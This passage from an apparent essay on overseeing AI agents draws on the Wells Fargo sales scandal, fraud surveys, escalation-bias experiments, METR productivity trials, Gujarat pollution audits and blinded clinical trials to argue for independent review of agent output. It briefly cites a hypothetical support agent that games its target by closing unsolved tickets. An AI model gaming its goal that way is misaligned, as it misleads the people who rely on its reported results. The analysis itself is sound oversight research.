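Separation did work in the end, when accounting staff outside Kerviel's desk uncovered the fraud while checking how much capital the bank had to hold in case its trading partners defaulted. He hadn't managed to hide his trades from this kind of check.

### Wells Fargo: goal-setters with power over their checkers

Of the three cases, Wells Fargo, a large US bank, most closely matches the support department. The leaders of its retail business, the Community Bank, set a target that other people met in ways that harmed customers. Those leaders also had much control over what the rest of the bank learned about it.

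Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from an inquiry by the bank's independent directors, says ultimate responsibility for the sales goals lay with Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the Community Bank, and her head of strategic planning. The goals counted products sold, such as accounts and credit cards, and kept rising until 2013. People in the bank called them "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Many branch employees feared losing their jobs if they fell short. Some opened accounts without the customer's consent, or moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look used. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank fired about 5,300 employees for such abuses between January 2011 and March 2016. 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017)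 puts the regulators' penalty at $185 million.

The goals contained a specification error. The leaders wanted customers to use more of the bank's services, but they asked for more products sold. In a 2004 email, Tolstedt wrote that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", but the inquiry found that she didn't follow her own advice. The person who sets a goal may understand its purpose better than anyone else and still judge people by the number.

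The Community Bank's group risk officer, its senior person responsible for risk, reported to Tolstedt and had a weaker, secondary reporting line to the bank's central risk staff. The inquiry found that she played the problem down. In 2012 she told the head of corporate security that his reporting made it sound "so much worse than it is". Later she challenged the investigators' figures on how many people the bank had fired, and a report to the board's Risk Committee left them out. The committee had asked for the total, but in May 2015 it received a figure of 230, and the board didn't learn about the 5,300 firings until September 2016.

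The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, worked outside the Community Bank. In 2012 he asked whether counting products led staff to sell things that weren't in customers' interests, but he had no power to order changes and depended on the group risk officer for much of what he knew. When a regional leader, Lisa Stevens, told him that the goals were unrealistic, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin. By the end of 2014 Loughlin believed that the Community Bank had made good progress. In February 2015 the risk report to the board lowered the risk rating for sales practices from "High" to "Medium". Three months later, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank.

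The bank's internal auditors were outside Tolstedt's authority but did no better. When they reviewed the incentive pay plans in 2012, they relied mainly on the plan documents and didn't interview any bankers. In December 2013 they rated the Community Bank's process for detecting sales abuses "Effective" because it found offenders and the bank fired them. They didn't investigate why there were so many offenders, so in effect they accepted Tolstedt's view that the trouble lay with individual employees.

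One group, the bank's internal investigations department, did question the goals. In August 2004 one of its managers reported that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating. The manager noted that two other banks had fired far fewer people after changing their incentives, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing the goals. The chief auditor received the report, but a memo to Tolstedt that December left out its content. The investigators were independent and had diagnosed the problem correctly, but they had no power to change the goals, which Wells Fargo kept for another 12 years.

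Whether the problem was visible also depended on which number people looked at. Wells Fargo was proud of its cross-sell figure, a measure of how many products its customers held. Consultants found that excluding accounts customers had never put money into lowered the figure by no more than 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14, so anyone who judged the business by it would have seen nothing wrong. A less prominent figure, the share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit from customers, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

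When John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, heard in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1% of Community Bank staff each year for sales abuses, he took this as good news because he thought the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught. An honest manager can easily make the same mistake with an AI agent. If she finds errors in 1% of its work but catches only a fifth of all errors, the true rate is 5%.

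Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk staff out of the business and into the central risk department in 2016, but the share of new accounts with money in them had been recovering since 2013 and exceeded 95% by 2016. Critical newspaper articles, lower sales goals and closer monitoring all came during those years, and their effects are hard to separate. The inquiry concluded that the only definitive remedy was to stop using sales goals to put pressure on staff. Risk staff with more independence might have forced that decision earlier, but someone else would still have had to change the goals.

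The inquiry wasn't fully independent either. A California State Assembly paper points out that the four directors who led it included the chair of the board's Risk Committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report largely ignored the board's own role. The report did criticise the board for not centralising the risk staff sooner. Since that finding reflected badly on the directors, it is more believable than their criticism of Tolstedt, who declined to be interviewed.

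### What 2,402 fraud cases add

Three famous scandals can't show how often weak checks contribute to fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so the typical fraud is probably smaller.

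The survey asked for the main control weakness behind each fraud. Respondents named a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. They named a lack of independent checks or audits in only 4%, though the first category could easily include missing independent checks. Respondents blamed overrides about as often when the culprit was an ordinary employee as when it was a manager or an executive, in about a fifth of cases for each group.

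Collusion was common, with 49% of cases involving at least two people. The median loss was $55,000 for people acting alone, $125,000 for two people, and $324,000 for three or more, possibly because bigger frauds need more people. Many thieves evidently find the accomplice they need to get around separation of duties. Separation may still prevent some fraud, since the survey excludes people who gave up because they couldn't find an accomplice.

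ACFE also compared losses at organisations that had a particular control with losses at those that didn't.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% lower |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% lower |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% lower |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% lower |
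| Independent audit committee | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% lower |

The independent audit committee does much worse than review by managers, which suggests that independence is not what matters most. A plausible reason is that managers and data monitors look at individual transactions, often soon after they happen, while an audit committee meets a few times a year and reads summaries. That fits the Société Générale case, where a manager who looked at the trades could have caught what several separate departments missed. However, these comparisons don't adjust for other differences between organisations. Those with active managers probably have other good practices, and 83% of the victims had external audits, so the few without them may be unusual in other ways.

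### Why detected frauds prove less than they seem to

Everyone in the survey was investigating a fraud, so it has no comparison group. To know whether missing controls make fraud more likely, one also needs to know how common they are among organisations in general. Let *q* be the share of all comparable organisations that lack controls, and suppose that the 33% in the survey is the share of victims that lacked them. An organisation without controls is then more likely to appear in the survey than one with controls by a factor of

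(0.33 / *q*) ÷ (0.67 / (1 − *q*)).

The factor depends on what share of all organisations lack controls, which is unknown because ACFE didn't survey organisations that had no fraud to report. If only 10% lack controls, the factor is about 4.4, which would be strong evidence that controls matter. If 33% lack them, it is 1, and controls make no difference. If half lack them, it is about 0.5, and organisations without controls would look safer.

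The 33% figure also depends on examiners' opinions. An examiner who already knows how a theft happened can nearly always think of a control that would have stopped it, and will be tempted to name that control as missing. The survey also leaves out undetected frauds. Good controls help expose fraud, so well-run organisations may be overrepresented, while an organisation with no checks may never find out that someone is stealing from it.

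A better method is to record weaknesses first and check for fraud later. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) linked companies' reported control weaknesses to later fraud. This avoids most hindsight bias, because nobody chose the weaknesses to explain a fraud they already knew about. It still doesn't prove the weaknesses caused the fraud, because careless or dishonest executives could cause both.

The three banks have the same selection problem. They are famous because they lost a lot of money, and nobody investigates a bank at length when its risk staff report to the business and do their job properly. Wells Fargo's managers had believed that their decentralised approach helped the bank get through the 2008 financial crisis with relatively little damage. They may have been right about credit risk but wrong about sales. The cases show convincingly how oversight can fail under these arrangements,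 but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

### What carries over to honest error

Leeson and Kerviel were hiding things. Most people who use AI agents have no reason to, so their mistakes are much easier to find. Kerviel forged emails and entered false trades, so a checker needed evidence that he couldn't tamper with. The support manager hasn't tampered with anything, and anyone who reads her closed tickets will see what happened. A company can therefore often use a cheaper check for honest error than a bank would use against fraud. It has less need to rotate reviewers or worry about bribes, and a surprise audit may still catch mistakes, though it loses its value as a deterrent.

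The Wells Fargo case applies best to overseeing AI agents because the bank's leaders probably didn't set out to have anyone cheat. The inquiry thought that Tolstedt and the group risk officer likely held back information to deal with the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage misconduct, though it called one of Tolstedt's presentations to the Risk Committee misleading. Even an honest manager who believes her project is basically sound might wait to report a problem until she has fixed it. If the evaluator hears about the agent only through her, the evaluator will probably share her optimism.

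Wells Fargo's internal auditors made a mistake that requires no bad motive, and a reviewer who checks an agent's work only against its brief can make the same mistake in good faith.

The branch employees are a less exact parallel because they cheated out of fear for their jobs, whereas the support agent had no such fear when it closed unsolved tickets. Taking pressure off the workers was a large part of the remedy at Wells Fargo, but it doesn't stop an agent from gaming its goal, so the goal itself has to change.

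The ACFE survey gives some idea of what a company may lose when agents replace people who could have reported a problem. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips and customers 21%, so employee tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds and customer tips 9%. The same proportions may not hold for honest mistakes, but a company with fewer employees to notice them depends more on its customers. It would help to give customers an easy way to complain and to send their complaints to someone other than the manager who set the target.

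## Experiments on people who judge what they chose

When a manager overrates her own project, investigators can seldom tell whether she was dishonest, hopeful or badly informed. Experimenters can narrow down the cause by showing the same results to people who made a choice and people who didn't, and comparing their judgments. Most of this research on escalation bias is about hiring and promotion.

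Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2016), in *Hiring and escalation bias in subjective performance evaluations*, credit Staw (1976) with one of the first statements of the idea that people feel committed to a decision once they have made it, and that their later decisions tend to favor it. Someone who hired a weak employee may keep praising him to justify the choice, or may sincerely judge his results more favorably than someone who didn't hire him would.

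### Rating someone one has promoted

Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) asked 298 business students to play the vice president of a large retail company. Some picked one of three fictional candidates to manage a store, while the rest learned that a predecessor had already picked one. All the students then read figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly, and decided what to do.

The students who had made the choice judged the manager more favourably. Morrison (2013), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, reports that they rated the manager's potential for promotion at 4.56 on average, against 3.87 from the others. They also gave bigger pay rises and more holiday, and were less willing to demote or lay off the manager. Angelovski and colleagues add that these students forecast higher sales and profits, so they seem to have believed in their choice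 as well as treating the manager generously.

The test statistics Morrison quotes imply gaps of about 0.27 standard deviations for the pay rise and 0.47 for demotion, if the two groups were about the same size. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

A small effect can still matter when many results are close to the passing standard. In the earlier worked example, 15% of an agent's results were bad. If quality follows a bell curve, an otherwise perfect judge who is too generous by 0.3 standard deviations would accept about 6 of every 15 bad results, all of them just below the standard.

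The students had no money at stake and were rating fictional people. The comparison also can't show whether the choosers were too kind or the others were too hard on a predecessor's pick, as new bosses sometimes are.

Schoorman (1988) studied how supervisors at a large public-sector organisation rated their employees. As Angelovski and colleagues describe it, the study compared three groups: employees the supervisor had no part in hiring, those the supervisor had helped to hire and wanted, and those the supervisor had helped to hire but hadn't wanted. Compared with employees they'd had no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had wanted and lower ratings to those they hadn't, though the second effect was weaker.

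The setting is much more realistic than a classroom, but nobody assigned employees to supervisors at random. Supervisors who are good at picking people would produce the same pattern without bias, because the people they backed would be better employees. Supervisors might also give favoured recruits more help. Without an outside rating of the same employees, we can't distinguish bias from a real difference in performance.

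*Bias in performance ratings* (Slaughter and Greguras, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which 210 participants each chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, each participant rated the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. Participants overrated the candidate they had chosen but didn't underrate the one they had rejected.

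For anyone overseeing an agent, a bias towards the chosen option is more worrying than a bias against rejected ones. A goal-setter usually sees only the option she chose, so a bias towards it could affect every review, while rejected options would rarely come up.

### Outside experts as a baseline

Angelovski and colleagues had university students in Barcelona do real work, then asked independent experts to grade it for comparison with the managers' grades. Students playing managers each started with one employee. They read candidates' answers to a ten-question personality questionnaire and each recommended one for a job. Each manager got the recommended candidate, but "top management" also assigned them one they had passed over.

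All three employees read a two-page business case and wrote answers to two open questions about it. The manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, and the grades determined how the employees split €36. Three experts experienced in marking such answers then graded them without knowing who had written each one.

The experiment had three versions, with 30 managers in each. In the basic version, managers received a fixed €12. In the second, managers first did the employees' task themselves. In the third, each manager received €30 minus the average number of points by which their grades differed from the experts'. The table shows how far the managers' average grades exceeded the experts'.

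| Employee | Basic version | Manager did the task first | Manager paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the manager | 16.0 points | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Passed over by the manager | 6.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| There from the start | 5.1 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Managers in the basic version were lenient with everybody, but they gave the employee they had chosen about 10 points more than leniency alone would explain. Angelovski and colleagues tested this using shares of each manager's total marks, which removes the effect of general leniency. The chosen employee got 35.7% of the managers' marks and 32.0% of the experts', a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). Managers gave the passed-over employee a slightly smaller share than the experts did, but that difference could easily be chance.

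Good hiring doesn't explain the difference. The candidates' personality traits didn't predict how well they did the task, and the experts thought the chosen employees had done slightly worse than the other two groups.

In the other two versions, managers gave the chosen employee almost exactly the same share as the experts did, but they now gave the rejected employee less than the experts did. This gap was clear when managers were paid for accuracy (28.5% against the experts' 32.4%) and less certain when they had done the task first. Angelovski and colleagues conclude that the bias had shifted from favouring the chosen employee to penalising the rejected one.

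The raw points suggest a milder interpretation. Managers still gave passed-over employees slightly higher grades than the experts did, and most of the extra generosity went to the employee who had been there from the start. The chosen employee's advantage over the passed-over one fell from about 10 points to 3 when managers had done the task and to 5 when they were paid for accuracy. Both changes seem to have reduced the favouritism, but 30 managers per version is too few to say by how much.

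Among managers who had done the task themselves, those with higher grades from the experts were more biased. Angelovski and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the cause, which seems plausible but rests on a regression with 30 people.

The employee who had been there from the start also graded the other two, knowing which of them the manager had chosen. These grades affected nobody's pay. In the basic version, this employee gave the chosen colleague 14 points more than the passed-over one, a bigger gap than the managers gave. The experts rated the two almost equally. These employees showed the same bias when managers had done the task first, but not when managers were paid for accuracy, and Angelovski and colleagues have no firm explanation for that.

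If this carries over to the support department, just knowing that the project was the manager's idea might be enough to bias her deputy towards it, even if the deputy didn't fear her or gain anything from the project.

### The same evidence, read more kindly

One explanation for escalation bias is that people look mainly at evidence that supports their earlier choice. If so, making a goal-setter read all the evidence might remove the bias. Kramer and Maas tested this explanation with eye tracking in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias* (2020). Participants played a manager who had recommended for or against an employee's promotion. They then rated that employee using a scorecard of good and bad performance figures.

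Those who had supported the promotion gave higher ratings, but they spent the same share of their attention on the favourable figures as those who had opposed it. People who looked more at those figures didn't give higher ratings, so the bias probably lies in how people weigh what they read.

This limits how much we can expect from telling the person who set an agent's goal to read its output. Reading fifty closed tickets would still show the support manager a problem that she couldn't see from the backlog figure. But if the answers are a mix of good and mediocre, she may read all of them and still be too generous. The experiment also used a scorecard that fits on one screen, so it doesn't rule out selective attention in someone with 3,000 tickets to choose from.

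### A test that mostly found nothing

Morrison ran her own experiment with 170 people, nearly half of whom had PhDs. They saw three job applicants, two of whom, A and B, had almost identical qualifications. About 55 people had no say in the hiring, and the rest recommended an applicant. Whether someone had a say depended on the day of the month they were born, which is close enough to random. The fictional company hired A regardless of the recommendations, so 65 people got the applicant they had recommended and 50 didn't.

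Everyone then read five descriptions of A's work, each worse than the one before. After each description they rated A from 1 to 7 and chose an action, from promotion with a bonus down to firing.

People who had recommended A were no more confident in A at the start than people who had no say. Seven of the ten later comparisons showed no reliable difference. The choosers rated A slightly higher on the first description, when the work was excellent (6.78 against 6.58), but they chose harsher actions on the fourth and fifth. On a scale where 1 meant firing and 2 a written warning, the choosers averaged 1.20 at the end and the others averaged 1.61. The difference is about 0.75 standard deviations, which is larger than any she quotes from the 1982 experiment and in the opposite direction.

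Morrison thinks having a say in the hiring may lead people to praise good work more and punish bad work more. Disappointment with one's own pick can't be the whole explanation, because by the end people who had recommended B were also harsher than those who had no say.

How much this counts against escalation bias is debatable. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a comparison of 65 people with 55 would detect it just over a third of the time, so seven null results aren't surprising. The two reversed results are harder to dismiss. But the applicants were so alike that recommending one may have involved little commitment. Many participants were probably professors of workplace psychology, who may have recognised the set-up. By the last description, A's work was so bad that almost everybody gave it the lowest rating, which left little room for generosity.

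She reported her experiment in a master's thesis, and null results like hers are easy to overlook, so escalation bias probably looks more reliable in the published studies than it is. Several laboratories have found the bias towards a chosen person, so it is probably real, but it seems modest and should matter most when a result is open to interpretation.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

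There is better evidence on the related question of whether people can tell how much AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they used it, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with models from early 2025.

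Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had cut task time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The measured times came from the developers' own records for each task, which contradicted their general impression. They could hardly have noticed this themselves, because each did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty. A company that wants to know whether an agent saves time would do better to record the time for each task than to ask people at the end.

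Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers, even though they had no work of their own to defend, so pride alone may not explain the developers' error. The outside experts probably shared the developers' belief that AI makes programming faster. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these experts made their predictions without watching any of the work.

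The trial tested how people judge their own speed, not how they judge the quality of their work. Another developer typically reviewed each pull request, but Becker and colleagues didn't ask anyone to watch the work and estimate how much time AI had saved. The trial therefore shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed with AI, but not that someone else would have judged it better.

The slowdown finding itself is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown.

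METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR didn't publish a new comparison of developers' impressions with their measured times in this update, so it is unclear whether developers have become better at judging AI's benefit or AI has improved enough to match their optimistic estimates.

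A later METR survey gives some reason to think this optimism persists. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. People may use AI to quickly build things their project hardly needs, such as an interactive dashboard. Someone who judges an agent by how much it produces won't notice that the project hardly needed the work.

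Seven people gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier overestimate and had become more realistic, but they may instead have overcorrected or done different work.

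METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers in future, rather than the workers. That might help, but a manager who chose the AI tools has her own decision to defend, so researchers would probably be the safer choice.

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a task whose results nobody needs to judge. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The program's running time shows who did better, regardless of what the participants think. Few of the tasks people give to agents can be measured this way.

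### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned either the person who briefed an AI agent or someone else to judge its output, though a small or recent one could have gone unnoticed. For now, any estimate of how biased goal-setters are about their agents has to be a guess based on other kinds of judgement.

Research on psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, comes fairly close to testing this. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), 31 people wrote prompts for an AI to produce short stories, and the researchers varied the minimum prompt length. People felt more ownership when they had to write longer prompts. A goal-setter who has worked hard on a detailed brief might therefore feel that the result is partly hers and judge it more kindly. This would be a drawback of detailed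 briefs, which are otherwise a good idea. However, people can feel that a story is their own without overrating it.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. One group would write briefs for agents and judge the output. A second group would judge the same output using only the briefs, and a third would also get the authors' explanations of each task's purpose. Experts would grade all the output as a baseline, and some of it would contain known execution and specification errors. Comparing the authors with the third group would come closest to isolating the bias, and comparing the second and third groups would show how much the explanations help.

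The researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than any of the hiring experiments had, but a company that runs thousands of agents could easily afford it.

### From choosing employees to choosing agents

Choosing an employee is in some ways like choosing an agent and writing its brief. In both cases someone decides with limited information, hands over the work, and later has to judge whether it went well. A bad result reflects on the person who decided, so the support manager who told her director that an agent would fix the backlog has much the same reason to see success as a vice president who promoted a store manager.

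But the hiring experiments test only part of what a goal-setter does. The participants chose a person, while the researchers set the task and usually the scale for judging it. None of the participants had to decide whether the task had been a mistake. Someone who set the task would have that decision to defend too, so her bias could be stronger than in these experiments. Or her knowledge of what she wanted could outweigh the bias.

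A goal-setter can also reject an agent's work and often get another version within the hour, whereas replacing a bad hire takes months and involves a painful conversation. She therefore has less reason to talk herself into accepting a poor result, and she can try two briefs and compare the results. These advantages apply only to work that stays inside the company until she accepts it, which excludes the support agent's messages to customers.

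A person overseeing an AI agent doesn't owe it the loyalty she might feel towards an employee she hired who has a family to support, and rejecting its work hurts nobody's feelings. This probably removes some of the leniency that Schoorman's field study found towards real employees, but not all of it, because the classroom participants favoured fictional people to whom they owed nothing.

However, some people become attached to their AI. Several respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt they had shaped an AI to suit them in a way nobody else had, and thought of it as their own. People can also feel strong ownership of things they couldn't have made alone, such as the illustrations for a graphic novel. They may then be fond of the result and poorly equipped to judge it.

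Cheap reruns and a lack of loyalty to the agent should both make it easier for a goal-setter to admit that the agent did its job badly, but they help less when she has to admit that she gave it the wrong job. If the agent ignores the brief, she can blame it or the company that sells it, and may even judge it more harshly than an outsider would, like the choosers in Morrison's later reviews. She can blame only herself when the agent faithfully follows a bad brief. Escalation bias is therefore likely to hide specification errors more than execution errors, though no experiment has tested this.

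Timing probably matters too. On the first day, before the support manager has promised anything, she can change the brief with little embarrassment. Once she has reported the smaller backlog to her director, she can't change the brief without explaining why the old figure was wrong.

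## Experiments that make the evaluator independent

The hiring experiments compared people who had made a choice with people who hadn't. Other experiments have changed who appoints evaluators, who pays them, what they know or whether anyone rechecks their work. The most useful of these is about factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid its auditor, though the rules seemed strict in other ways. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed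 inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

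- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 in the first year. Plants under the old system paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, auditors earned between about $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

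Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler fumes, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. Some auditors had probably made up their readings, since the usual fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

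Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit under the old system was 29 percentage points higher than the share the rechecks found. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Around three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison. After adjusting for this, Duflo and colleagues found that the new system narrowed the gap by 19 points, compared with 23 before the adjustment.

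In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Compared with its own work under the old rules, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new ones, so the change was not only due to the new system attracting more honest auditors. These firms had always been outsiders with no part in running the plants, but they weren't independent under the old system because a plant that disliked a report could hire another firm next time.

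About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system than in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of breaking the rules.

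Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Plants responded to honest reports only where somebody was likely to act on them. Wells Fargo's investigators had also sent an honest report, but the bank kept its sales goals.

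Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the package worked

The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change, because every plant under the new system got all four. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, leaving about 30 plants in each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small even to test each change separately.

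They also doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, the auditor has a reason to skip the sampling. And if nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can accept a higher fee and carry on as before.

Auditors under the new system reported more pollution even in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other three changes together must have had some effect. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while it stayed flat in plants under the old system.

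Duflo and colleagues see the jump as evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise which auditors got accuracy pay within the new system. They had also used each auditor's first-year readings to show them how the pay formula worked, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning how inaccurate they had been. A company could give its reviewers the same information without paying them a bonus.

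The evidence on rechecking alone is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked at a plant reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. A recent recheck made no difference at plants under the new system, where auditors already expected rechecks.

In many companies, a "calibration committee", usually made up of senior managers, similarly reviews the ratings that supervisors give their staff and changes any that seem wrong. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) studied records from 2010 to 2012 for 952 supervisors at an international professional services firm. These supervisors had much the same reason to be lenient as the support manager, because high ratings for their team made them look good.

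When the committee saw signs that a supervisor had inflated ratings for her own benefit, the supervisor's rating tended to fall. Supervisors who distinguished more clearly between strong and weak staff were more likely to be promoted. The committee therefore seems to have corrected supervisors' mistakes and also given them a reason to judge well.

But the study was observational, and all the supervisors worked under the committee system, so it doesn't show whether the committee made ratings more accurate. The careful raters may also have earned their promotions in other ways, although Grabner and colleagues adjusted for other signs of performance. And the committee gets some of its information from the supervisors whose ratings it reviews, so a supervisor with a good explanation may get past it if it doesn't look further, as happened at Société Générale.

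### Bias that people don't notice in themselves

Someone who judges her own project too kindly often doesn't know that her judgement is wrong, unlike an auditor who makes up a reading. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied how conflicts of interest affect people's public statements and private judgements. Ties to someone with an interest in the outcome easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said.

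This is less encouraging than the apparent success of accuracy pay in Gujarat, but the two findings are compatible. A bonus gives a liar a reason to stop, but someone who sincerely misjudges a result may try hard to earn the bonus and still be wrong. Pollution readings also leave less room for interpretation than most judgements about quality. The Barcelona result falls between the two, since paying managers for accuracy seemed to reduce their favouritism but didn't clearly remove it.

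For judgements that depend on interpretation, choosing an evaluator with no ties to the project is therefore probably safer than paying an involved one to be accurate. The support manager's deputy, for example, would be a poor choice even with a bonus for finding mistakes.

### Assessors who don't know who got the treatment

Medical researchers can reduce this kind of bias by blinding, which means hiding from the assessor which patients got the new treatment. An assessor who hopes the treatment works then can't favour the patients who received it, so researchers don't need to find assessors who have no preference.

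*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compares how blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, in 21 trials covering 4,391 patients. In 15 of the trials, the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better than the blinded assessors did. Both kinds of assessor judged every patient in most of the trials, so differences between patients or treatments can't explain much of the disagreement.

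Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the bias by comparing odds ratios, here the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the old one. A lower ratio favors the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which exaggerated the new treatment's benefit by 36%.

An invented trial shows how few judgements this takes. Suppose that blinded assessors count 40 failures among 100 patients on the new treatment and 50 among 100 on the old one. The odds ratio is

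(40/60) ÷ (50/50) ≈ 0.67.

If unblinded assessors count only 30 failures on the new treatment, the odds ratio becomes

(30/70) ÷ (50/50) ≈ 0.43,

which is 0.64 times the first figure. They only had to judge 10 of the 200 patients more kindly. In the real trials, changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial. Even with a higher rate of agreement, assessments could still be biased if most of the disagreements were in the same direction. A company that tests its reviewers by how often they agree should therefore also check who is more lenient when they disagree.

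Unblinded assessors were more lenient than blinded ones, especially towards patients on the new treatment. They counted 35% fewer failures in that group and 18% fewer in the comparison group. A medical trial compares the two groups, so leniency towards both partly cancels out. A manager deciding whether one agent's work is good enough makes no such comparison, so the 35% figure is more relevant to her, provided that the blinded assessors were right about which patients had failed.

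The size of the average bias is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.96 around the estimate of 0.64, and the bias varied enormously between trials. Assessors who were more involved in the trial were not clearly more biased. This is some evidence against the idea that a stake causes the bias, though 21 trials are too few to settle the question. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspect that some assessors were neutral, in which case the bias among those with a strong preference would be larger than the average.

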